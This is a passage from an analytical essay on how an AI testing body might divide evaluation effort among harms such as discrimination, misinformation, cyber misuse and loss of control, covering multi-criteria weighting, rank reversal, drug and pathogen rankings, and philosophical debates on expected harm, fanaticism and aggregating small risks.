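Krisper would replace risk matrices with estimates in real quantities, each with a range, and combine them by simulation. This is clearly better for fuel leaks, which analysts can measure in pounds, and for fraud, which they can measure in euros. It helps less with comparing fraud and discrimination, because they have no common unit.

Risk matrices also have practical advantages. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of safety in electric aircraft, lists their weaknesses but adapts one on the grounds that matrices are easy to understand, prompt discussion and make priorities somewhat more consistent. Consistency alone is a weak defence, because consistent priorities can still be wrong.

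A better defence is that people can inspect a published scale and correct it. Staff who divide a budget by private judgement may also value a death at $100,000 in one case and $1 million in another, but nobody could show it. Because Saeri and colleagues published their anchors, anyone can calculate the implied rates, notice that no level covers a $50 billion loss, or object to where the scale places authoritarian rule. They had already changed one threshold tenfold after an early test on six experts. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a standard way to report AI security incidents, makes a similar case for recording harm even though its extent can be inherently uncertain.

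The study's data are public, so an analyst who thinks catastrophe should count for 1,000 times as much as severe harm can recalculate every average in an afternoon. Changing an anchor is harder. If staff decided that an authoritarian takeover in one country belongs at level 5, they couldn't update the misinformation figure without asking the experts again, because the experts' percentages don't show which column they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors. This would help, but a panel of AI specialists has no special authority to decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of free elections.

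A testing body running its own survey could ask for a separate rating in each column. Staff could then see whether a risk scored highly because of deaths, money or lost rights, and changing one anchor would affect only one set of ratings. But they would have ten ratings for every risk and still have to decide how much to weight each kind of harm.

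## Scoring harms on several criteria and weighting them

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for deciding openly between options. Staff choose criteria, score every option on each one, and decide how much each criterion should count. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out much of the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Public bodies have since used versions of these methods to rank illegal drugs, bacteria and national disasters.

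### The additive model

The most common version gives each option a total:

total = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub> × *v*<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *v* is the option's score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the testing body with 100 evaluator-weeks scores its four harm areas on three criteria, where a higher score means more harm:

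| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People reached now | Hardly anyone | 10 million people a year |
| Worst plausible outcome | No large disaster | 10,000 deaths, or something equally bad |
| Violation of rights | The mildest of the four harm areas | The gravest of the four |

The staff can't agree on weights, so they try two sets. The first puts most of the weight on harm people already suffer, and the second puts most of it on the worst case. The figures are invented.

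| Harm area | People reached now | Worst plausible outcome | Violation of rights | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 70 | 0 | 100 | 68 | 34 |
| Misinformation | 100 | 30 | 30 | 58 | 44 |
| Cyber misuse | 50 | 70 | 0 | 34 | 52 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 100 | 40 | 36 | 68 |

For example, discrimination's total under the first weights is 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 68. Under the second weights, discrimination falls from first place to last, and loss of control rises from third to first.

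The other two harm areas can also come first, so the scores alone don't rule out any of the four as the top priority. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, misinformation scores highest at 79. With weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, cyber misuse scores highest at 62, just ahead of loss of control at 60.

The staff can still find out which disagreements about weights change the top priority. If rights and people reached always get equal weights, discrimination comes first when the worst outcome gets less than about 0.39 of the total weight, and loss of control comes first above that. Two colleagues who favour 0.5 and 0.7 for the worst outcome therefore agree on the top priority, but two who favour 0.3 and 0.5 do not.

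Scores need the same checking as weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's manual on public spending, has an example in which Option A beats Option C by 85 to 78.5. After a small change in the weights, C wins by 83 to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in an earlier table and 80 in the later ones. With 40, A would win under both sets of weights.

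Dividing the budget in proportion to the totals is also unsound, because the shares depend on where the scales start. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, warns that only the differences between such totals have meaning, because the zero is arbitrary. Cyber misuse, for example, scores 0 for rights because it is the mildest of the four harms on that criterion, even though stealing someone's medical records violates their rights. With the first weights, proportional division would give discrimination 68 ÷ 196 of the 100 evaluator-weeks, or about 35, and cyber misuse 17. If the staff had made the same judgments but started every scale at 50 and kept the same steps, every total would be 50 points higher, and discrimination would get 30 weeks and cyber misuse 21.

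### Asking about swings

A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, not just on how important it is. Inexperienced analysts often overlook this and ask people only how important each criterion is. The Treasury supplement gives the example of a family choosing a car. The family would probably call safety very important and give it a large weight, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should have a small weight.

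A swing weight depends instead on how much the step from the bottom of a scale to the top matters. The testing body could set its weights like this:

1. The staff describe the bottom and top of each scale, as in the first table.
2. They imagine a harm that scores 0 on all three criteria, and ask which single rise from 0 to 100 would make it worst. They rate that rise 100.
3. They rate the other rises against it. Suppose they think that reaching 10 million people and the gravest violation of rights are equally bad, so both get 100, and that the rise in the worst outcome is half as bad, so it gets 50.
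4. They divide each rating by the sum of all three, which is 250. The weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

These answers commit the staff to saying that going from hardly anyone to 10 million people a year is twice as bad as going from no disaster to 10,000 deaths. Some of them may want to take that back once they see it written down, and it is better to find this out before the budget is final. The claim is an exchange rate, like those implied by the anchors of a severity scale, except that here somebody asked the staff for it directly.

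The Government Analysis Function recommends asking people to rank the swings before rating them, because people repeat their rankings more reliably than their ratings. It also has subject experts judge how an option performs and a different group, the decision stakeholders, judge how much that performance matters. A malware specialist might therefore estimate how many hospitals an attack could reach without setting the weights.

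The guide keeps cost out of the weighted total so that analysts can compare each option's benefit with its cost afterwards. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026), by contrast, rank AI diagnostic tools for a hospital by accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost together. A testing body would do better to follow the guide, because it has to divide evaluator-weeks, and a total that already includes them can't show how much benefit each week brings.

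Under British policy, officials making public spending decisions may use the method to narrow down a long list of options, but must compare the shortlisted ones by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. A testing body that can't put the harms it tests for in a common unit would struggle to make that comparison.

### When a scale changes and the weights don't

Swing weights are valid only for the scales people had in mind when they set the weights. Suppose the staff use the second set of weights, and then new research convinces them that the worst plausible outcome of losing control of an AI system is 100,000 deaths instead of 10,000. They make 100,000 deaths the top of the scale. Loss of control still scores 100, but the other scores on that criterion fall to a tenth of their old values: 7 for cyber misuse, 3 for misinformation and 0 for discrimination.

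If the staff forget to change the weights, they get the totals in the third column:

| Harm area | Original total | New scores, old weights | New scores, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 34 | 34 | 5.3 |
| Misinformation | 44 | 27.8 | 6.9 |
| Cyber misuse | 52 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| Loss of control | 68 | 68 | 95 |

Cyber misuse has dropped from second place to last, although there is no new information about cyber misuse, discrimination or misinformation, and nobody's values have changed. The total for loss of control is still 68, even though the research made it look ten times worse.

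The mistake is in the weight of 0.6, which was based on a step of 10,000 deaths, while the step is now 100,000. If ten times as many deaths is ten times as bad, the worst outcome should count for 30 times as much as each of the other criteria instead of 3 times. The new weights are about 0.94 for the worst outcome and 0.03 for each of the others. They restore the original order and put loss of control far ahead, which is right if the staff accept both the research and the assumption about deaths.

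This error is easy to make when the options set the ends of a scale, as they do for rights in this example. Any new harm area worse for rights than discrimination, or less harmful to them than cyber misuse, would stretch the scale, and someone would have to ask the weighting questions again.

### When the answer is "it depends"

Adding up scores assumes that the rate at which people trade one criterion against another does not depend on the level of a third. Decision analysts call this mutual preferential independence.

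Suppose the staff score cyber-attacks by the money lost, the hours a hospital's computers are down, and whether the hospital has a working back-up system. They ask a doctor how much lost money would be as bad as one more hour of downtime. The doctor says it depends on the back-up, because an hour is a nuisance with a good one but patients may die without one. No single weight for an hour of downtime can be right in both cases.

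The Government Analysis Function advises practitioners to treat "it depends" as a warning. Its usual remedy is to choose different criteria. Here the staff could replace downtime and back-up with the number of patients who miss urgent treatment, which the doctor could compare directly with money.

The three criteria in the invented table don't cover how likely the worst outcome is, but adding likelihood as a fourth would cause a similar problem. A trivial harm that is certain to happen would get 100 points for likelihood, and a disaster that could never happen would still get all its points for severity. How much a higher probability matters depends on how bad the harm would be, so the staff should multiply likelihood by severity, or at least keep the two scores separate.

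### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose someone proposes loss of public trust as another criterion. When people learn that a bank's AI system has refused loans because of ethnicity, they trust AI less, so discrimination would score highly on trust largely because it scores highly on rights. The staff would be counting much of the same harm twice. The Treasury supplement advises against criteria that directly influence one another, but adds that a correlation between scores isn't enough reason to remove a criterion unless there is a clear causal link. That seems right, because attacks that cause large financial losses may also tend to kill people, and both harms count.

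Splitting a criterion can have the same effect even if the parts don't overlap. Suppose the staff give all three criteria equal weight to avoid arguing about weights. They then split the worst plausible outcome into worst-case deaths and worst-case economic damage. Each harm area gets the same score on both parts as it had on the original criterion, and the staff give all four criteria equal weight.

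| Harm area | Three equal criteria | After the split, four equal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 56.7 | 42.5 |
| Misinformation | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| Cyber misuse | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| Loss of control | 46.7 | 60.0 |

Discrimination falls from first place to last because the worst outcome now has half the weight instead of a third. If the two parts had shared the original third, with a sixth each, none of the totals would have changed. Equal weights give influence to whoever writes the list of criteria, even though they can look neutral. A hierarchy helps because staff can weight the worst outcome as a whole and then divide that weight between its parts.

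### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, participants compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method then uses all the answers to calculate weights that add up to 1, and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who rates privacy as twice as important as jobs, and jobs as three times as important as regulation, should rate privacy as six times as important as regulation.

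*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025) applies these comparisons to six concerns about AI. The analysis covered four chatbots and 38 academics and doctoral students. Six more people were excluded because their answers were too inconsistent. The academics gave 48.5% of the weight to two concerns: data privacy and security, and ethical and moral considerations. The chatbots gave 67% to privacy and security together with economic disruption.

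The study is a poor model for a testing body. Participants compared the concerns directly, without criteria or ranges, so they answered the question about importance that swing weighting is meant to replace. The concerns also overlap, since the description of ethical considerations includes both bias and privacy. The instructions used "strongly more important" for a 5 in one example and a 7 in another. The most consistent participant, with a perfect score, had rated all six concerns as equally important, so a good consistency score is little evidence that the answers are sensible. According to the abstract, both groups ranked social and cultural resistance last, but in the results the academics ranked limits on resources and infrastructure slightly lower (0.085 against 0.093), and in the discussion the chatbots ranked regulation last.

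The full process also compares the options under each criterion, usually scaling their scores to add up to 1. This scaling can produce rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the options already on the list. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of an existing option can cause this.

In an invented example, discrimination reaches three times as many people as cyber misuse, the worst outcome of cyber misuse is four times as bad as that of discrimination, and the two criteria have equal weight. Someone then splits cyber misuse into attacks by criminals and attacks by governments, and the staff rate each the same as the original entry on both criteria.

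| Entries on the list | Harm area | People reached | Worst outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Discrimination | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.475 |
| Two | Cyber misuse | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Three | Discrimination | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0.356 |
| Three | Each cyber entry | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.322 |

Adding a second cyber entry moves discrimination ahead of cyber misuse. The new entry shares the points under each criterion with the old ones, and it takes most from the criterion on which cyber misuse was strong. In the additive model with fixed scales, the new entry would get the same total as the first cyber entry, and the existing totals would not change.

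Critics and defenders have argued about this for decades. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella point out that it violates a common principle of rational choice, that the order of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Defenders reply that a new option sometimes should affect the order, for example when scarcity makes something valuable, as it may with paintings. But dividing cyber misuse into two lines doesn't make discrimination any worse. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that reversal doesn't in itself invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify where the method is suitable. It looks unsuitable for a list of AI harms, because staff can divide the list in many ways.

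Kazibudzki (2022) argues in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* that the weights are only uncertain estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Nobody should rely on a small gap between two totals, but the ranking in the case above reverses even though every ratio is exact, so estimation error can't be the whole explanation.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes tying the weights to how the scores add up. The staff would then raise the weight of the worst outcome from 0.50 to about 0.59 when they added the third entry, which would put both cyber entries ahead of discrimination again. The repair for the stretched scale is similar, because there too the meaning of a point changed while the weights stayed the same.

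### Twenty drugs and sixteen criteria

The best-known use of weighted criteria to rank harms is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010). At a one-day workshop, members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to other people. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine.

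Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected to both the calculation and its purpose. They argued that the British team had added harm to users, measured per person, to harm to others, measured mostly for the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 overall and GHB, a sedative, scored 19, but few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm, when Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. Both drugs scored 37 for harm to users, so the much larger number of smokers was reflected only in the scores for harm to others.

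A testing body could easily make the same mistake. In the invented table, the score for people reached concerns the whole population, but the staff might score the violation of rights with a single victim in mind. They would then add the number of victims to the harm per victim, when they should multiply the two.

Caulkins and colleagues also denied that the criteria were independent. A harmless substance that people can't stop taking, such as water, is not much of a problem, and neither is a deadly one that nobody wants to take, such as arsenic. A drug that is both harmful and hard to give up is a serious problem, but a weighted sum misses this because it gives points for dependence and damage separately.

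They added that weights are value judgements, so the public can't just leave them to scientists. In their view, even a perfect ranking would not settle which drugs to ban, because some harms, such as the cost of prisons, come from the law rather than the drug. Governments also choose between policies rather than individual drugs. For example, some cut-off points on the British scale would mean banning crack but allowing powder cocaine, which would be odd because people can easily make crack from powder.

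Caulkins and colleagues would replace the single ranking with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the current law and one under a proposed change. A testing body could likewise show each harm with and without the action that an evaluation might prompt. This would be more useful to decision-makers than a total, though they would still have to weigh the different harms against each other.

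According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt defended the ranking by saying that it "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He added that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to a single point when they classify it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that decisions made without the ranking involve no weights, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the ranking adds harm per user to total harm. The team could have fixed that problem and still produced a ranking.

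A team led by Broman (2026) repeated the exercise for the United States with 17 experts, 19 drugs and 18 criteria. Fentanyl came first with 90, and alcohol was fifth with 73. Lawrence Phillips, who co-wrote the British study, ran the meeting. When some participants wanted to score the number of users separately from the harm to each one, he told them that panels in earlier studies had considered both together. His statement conflicts with the account by Caulkins and colleagues. Tobacco and GHB had equal scores for harm to users, which suggests that the number of users had little effect on that part of the total, at least in the British study.

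The American team also split a criterion, moving criminal records and imprisonment from the British criterion for loss of tangible things, such as a job or a home, to a new one for legal consequences. Splitting doesn't distort a total if people weight the parts by their swings, as this panel did. Some definitions overlap, however. Crime is its own criterion, but it is also listed as an example of economic cost, along with police and prisons.

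The results hardly changed when the team varied the weights. Even with no weight on harm to users, the only change among the top seven drugs was that crack and methamphetamine swapped places. The scores also correlated strongly with the British ones, at 0.87. Broman's team takes this as evidence of validity, but the two panels used nearly the same criteria and the same method, which weakens that evidence.

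### Bacteria and national disasters

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses weighted criteria to decide which drug-resistant bacteria most need new medicines. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) describes how it scored 24 types on eight criteria, including deaths, number of cases, how easily the infection spreads and how well existing drugs treat it. To set the weights, 79 experts each answered a series of questions, typically about 43, that compared two alternatives. Total scores ranged from 28% to 84%, and the WHO then sorted the bacteria into critical, high and medium priority.

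The experts' answers were less stable than the final list. The survey asked two questions twice, and only 63% of the experts answered both consistently. Experts from poorer countries put less weight on whether drugs exist to treat an infection (17%, against 21% overall) and more on the number of cases (14%, against 11%). But the ranking barely changed when Sati and colleagues recalculated it for different groups or left out the least consistent experts. An average can also hide wide disagreement. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective* reports a French survey of 77 experts in which the share of patients who die had an average weight of 16, with a standard deviation of 7.

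The criteria for bacteria have some of the faults that Caulkins and colleagues found in the drug study. The number of cases and years lived with disability are separate criteria, although more cases mean more such years. Deaths are scored as the share of patients who die, and the total adds that share to the number of cases, when multiplying them would give the number of deaths. The ranking also depends on how analysts group the bacteria. One family had three entries, in first, fifth and twelfth place, which the published list merges into a single entry in first place.

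Rankings of AI harms may be less stable than these. The drug rankings are probably stable partly because a drug that is bad on one criterion tends to be bad on many others, so most sets of weights give a similar order. The invented AI scores follow the opposite pattern, with the worst catastrophe in the harm area that affects the fewest people now. If real AI harms are like that, the ranking will depend much more on the weights, and a testing body may prefer methods that don't need one fixed set of them.

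The Dutch government's national risk assessment, which began in the late 2000s, is closer to what an AI testing body must do because it compares harms as different as floods, pandemics and cyber-attacks. Experts write a scenario for each and rate its impact from A to E on ten criteria, including deaths, financial cost, damage to nature and harm to democratic institutions. Analysts combine the ratings into one impact score and try other weights to see whether the ranking of scenarios changes. They plot likelihood on a separate axis instead of adding it to the impact score.

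Letter ratings can't be added, though, so the analysts have to decide how many points each letter is worth. If A to E are worth 1 to 5 points, two criteria rated C total 6 and outweigh one rated E. If each letter is worth three times the one before, nine Cs equal one E.

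## Rare catastrophes and frequent lesser harms

Deciding how many Cs equal one E is especially hard when the E is a disaster that may never happen and the Cs are happening already. Some people think the answer for AI is obvious because loss of control could kill everyone, so even a small chance of it matters more than harms that affect far fewer people.

### The expected-harm argument

The argument for putting loss of control first has four premises:

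1. Effort should follow expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.
2. Harm adds up across people without limit.
3. Estimates of the probability of losing control of AI are good enough to use.
4. Testing lowers the risk.

Suppose the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people next year is one in a million. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

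Suppose also that criminals use AI to attack 100 hospitals in the same year and 20 patients die in each attack, for a total of 2,000 deaths. Loss of control still ranks first because its expected deaths are higher. If the real chance of losing control is one in 100,000, its expected deaths rise to 80,000, 40 times as many as the attacks cause. If the chance is one in ten million, its expected deaths fall to 800 and the attacks are worse.

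The gap is far larger if future generations count. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) cites a conservative estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, and the expected harm from loss of control would still exceed that from the hospital attacks even if the staff had overestimated the probability of loss of control by a factor of 10,000. This assumes that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, which many people deny.

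Even if the staff accept all four premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The 8,000 deaths are the whole risk, and the staff need to know how much of it their work would remove. If a year of tests removed a hundredth of the risk from loss of control, it would save 80 expected lives. If the same effort prevented a tenth of the deaths from hospital attacks, it would save 200. The first premise should therefore be about the reduction in expected harm, which depends on whether anyone would act on the results.

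### Estimating a probability without past cases

The probability of AI causing human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there are none. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that data for unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable, which limits attempts to quantify them. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten.

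Staff who can't choose between estimates might average them. If they find one in ten million, one in a million and one in 100,000 equally plausible, the expected deaths are

(800 + 8,000 + 80,000) ÷ 3 = 29,600.

The highest estimate supplies 90% of the total. Supporters of the expected-harm argument can fairly say that staff who can't rule out the high estimate should take it seriously. But the average is easy to push up. If a colleague adds an estimate of one in 10,000 and the staff give it equal weight, the expected deaths rise to 222,200. So even if the staff include every estimate, they still have to judge how much evidence supports each one.

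Another response is precaution. Kasirzadeh describes an approach that does not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to withhold protection against a possible catastrophe. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, observes that American environmental, health and safety rules commonly require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. He defends this by arguing that avoiding serious physical harm takes priority over providing benefits, because such harm impairs people's ability to pursue almost any goal.

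Precaution helps a regulator who must choose between a safeguard and a company's profits. A testing body usually has to choose between two harms, and precaution is a reason to test for both. It counts against giving loss of control no effort just because nobody knows the probability, but it doesn't determine whether the area should get 10 evaluator-weeks or 60.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

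If harms can be unlimited in size, multiplying probability by size leads to what philosophers call fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes this as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A testing body that accepted this view would have to abandon all its work on hospital attacks to focus on an almost impossible disaster, if that disaster were big enough.

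Most people find that absurd, but it is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

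Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of these features:

- It is reckless, so it recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- It is timid, so it sometimes permits refusing a gain of any size to avoid a tiny fall in probability.
- It is non-transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

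One argument against timidity, which sounds like common sense, uses a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the usual number of lives by ten and takes one life from the unlucky case. After 1,000 changes, the unlucky case saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, but a win usually saves an astronomical number of lives. Someone who thinks no number of extra lives could make up for that fall has to identify a change that did not improve the raffle.

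One way to be timid is to ignore any outcome below a threshold probability. The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* mentions that Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, suggested one in 10,000. But whether a risk counts then depends on how people describe the outcomes. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is one in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. If an analyst lists ten ways it could happen, each with a chance of one in 20,000, all ten fall below the threshold and the analyst ignores the whole risk.

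Beckstead and Thomas discuss a repair called tail discounting, which uses the probability of an outcome *at least that bad*. That probability is one in 2,000 however the analyst divides the list. According to a summary of her work, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that extinction still counts under tail discounting as long as outcomes better and worse than extinction both have meaningful probabilities.

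Another way is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. But if the world is already close to the limit, further improvements count for very little, so the value of helping people in poverty could depend on how well things went long ago in other galaxies. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

Accepting fanaticism is no easier than rejecting it. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories rank even the smallest chance of an infinite gain above any finite gain. A testing body that followed such a theory could not limit itself to testing for loss of control, because someone could always propose a less likely disaster with infinite stakes. According to a summary of his work, Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position, in which people may choose either a modest certain good or a tiny chance of a vast one. That would leave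 the testing body free to divide its effort in many ways.

This debate may matter less for AI than it first appears. Even the lowest forecasting-tournament estimate for a catastrophe by 2030, 0.01%, equals Buffon's threshold, and many experts give much higher figures. But the difference that one programme of tests makes may be tiny. If the risk is 1% and a programme removes a ten-thousandth of it, the chance of catastrophe falls by one in a million. A thousand such programmes could together remove about a tenth of the risk, but none of them would happen if every team ignored its own small contribution.

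### Whether enough small harms outweigh a death

Assuming that harm adds up without limit can also favour frequent harms, since enough of them would outweigh any disaster of a fixed size. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon challenged this addition in 1998 with the example of Jones, a worker receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think someone should rescue Jones at once, however many millions are watching.

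Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough small harms outweigh a death. Some large number of mutilations is worse than one death, and some larger number of slightly less serious injuries is worse than those mutilations. The chain continues through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step is right and "worse than" is transitive, some vast number of headaches is worse than one death.

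Norcross adds that people already accept trades like this. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, but most people don't think the government must impose one. To the objection that drivers choose to take the risk, he answers that some of the victims are children, and that others die from the extra pollution without going near a car.

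Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends the intermediate position that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. He argues that someone who can either avoid a harm to themselves or save a stranger's life may choose to avoid paraplegia, but not a headache. In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% took this position, 31.2% said that neither harm could ever outweigh a death, and 4.1% said that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, so the survey shows only that the position appeals to more people than its few published defenders.

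The middle position can produce circular preferences. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* responds to another objection, from Joe Horton, that on some versions of the position, two groups that each deserve priority can lose it when they are merged. A testing body might therefore reach different answers depending on whether its staff compared programmes one at a time or all together.

Voorhoeve's test would also change what evaluators need to measure. Suppose that of the 10,000 people whom the bank wrongly refused a loan, 9,900 had to postpone buying a car and 100 lost their homes. Nobody may let a stranger die to get a car sooner, so those 9,900 refusals could never outweigh a patient's death. Losing a home might be serious enough to count. The staff would need to know how the losses were spread between people, which a total such as £5 million in extra borrowing costs would not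 show.

### Many people who each face a small risk

Limits on adding up small harms may seem to protect the victims of a catastrophe, but Curran argues that they weaken the case for preventing one. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Alternatively, he can fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for 100 million people:

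100,000,000 × (1/1,000,000 − 1/2,000,000) = 50 expected lives.

The research saves five times as many lives in expectation, but it raises each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. If claims that small cannot add up to outweigh the claims of people facing certain death, Arthur should treat the patients.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts the middle position on headaches but disagrees about risks of death. He compares 8 million New Yorkers, who face a one-in-10,000 chance of all dying together, with 100 Texans who will certainly die. Protecting the New Yorkers would save 800 lives in expectation, and Francis thinks that is the right choice. He also imagines a lottery that is certain to kill 800 of the New Yorkers, with no way to know which ones. It seems clearly wrong to save one known person instead of those 800, even though each New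 Yorker faces a risk of only one in 10,000.

In the New York lottery, 800 people will certainly die, while in the original case probably nobody will. This is also the main difference between hospital attacks and loss of control. But any one New Yorker faces the same chance of death in both New York cases, and Francis objects that treating the cases differently fails to respect people as separate individuals. His conclusion seems more plausible than Curran's, since hers would also make it hard to justify preparing for an unlikely pandemic while any patient needed expensive treatment.

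### Discrimination as a wrong

People may accept all this about deaths and headaches and still object to including discrimination in a sum of harms, because they think the bank's refusals are wrong apart from any loss they cause. On this view, each applicant has a complaint against the bank that doesn't depend on how many others it refused.

This is a strong argument about what the bank may do, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. The number of people wronged still matters. If one lender wrongly refuses 10,000 people and another ten, staff who can examine only one lender's software should normally examine the first. Other harms can also be wrongs. Criminals who shut down a hospital wrong its patients, and a developer who recklessly releases a system it can't control might wrong the people harmed. The staff therefore have a good reason to count discrimination as worse than its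 losses alone would suggest, but not to put it ahead of everything else.

### Harms that nobody can undo

After a false match, the police can correct a record and the government can replace the software. Nobody could make such corrections after human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. People who prioritize loss of control often rely on this difference, because societies usually learn about technologies by making mistakes and fixing them.

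The risk of a catastrophe such as loss of control is a better reason to test early than to test more. A bias test that happens a year late is still useful, although more people suffer in the meantime, but a test for loss of control has to happen before the event. Evaluators might therefore test a new model for loss of control first and still spend more weeks on bias over the year.

An estimate that includes 100 trillion future people already accounts for the permanence of extinction, so giving extra weight to irreversible harm would count it twice. The deaths of the 20 patients in a hospital attack are also permanent, but in that case other people survive to investigate the attack and prevent the next one.

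### Present harms that accumulate

So far, the comparison has treated loss of control as the route to catastrophe and the other harms as limited. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh develops this idea by contrasting two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

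Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracy, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, governments fail to cooperate and regional conflicts become larger wars.

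One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Greater connection makes a global crisis more likely, but it doesn't show that the crisis would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations, although researchers still have to develop and validate them.

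The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, but it shows a weakness in the expected-harm argument. If the chance of an accumulative catastrophe were also one in a million, the same 8,000 expected deaths would be a reason to work on misinformation and cyber misuse. Kasirzadeh concludes that research on how social harms compound deserves as much attention as research on decisive disasters.

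That conclusion is too strong without some estimate of how likely each route is. It also doesn't support every test for a present harm, since Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. A test of whether AI can help attackers shut down a power grid clearly fits the scenario. The link between one bank's loan software and the end of civilisation is much weaker, and the better reason to test the software is the harm it could do to loan applicants.

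### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Many critics of the expected-harm argument worry mainly that it draws attention away from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. It argues that people can care about both and about the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the evidence for distraction. For example, the release of ChatGPT might explain both the boom in AI investment and the growing fear of extinction, even if the fear didn't cause the boom.

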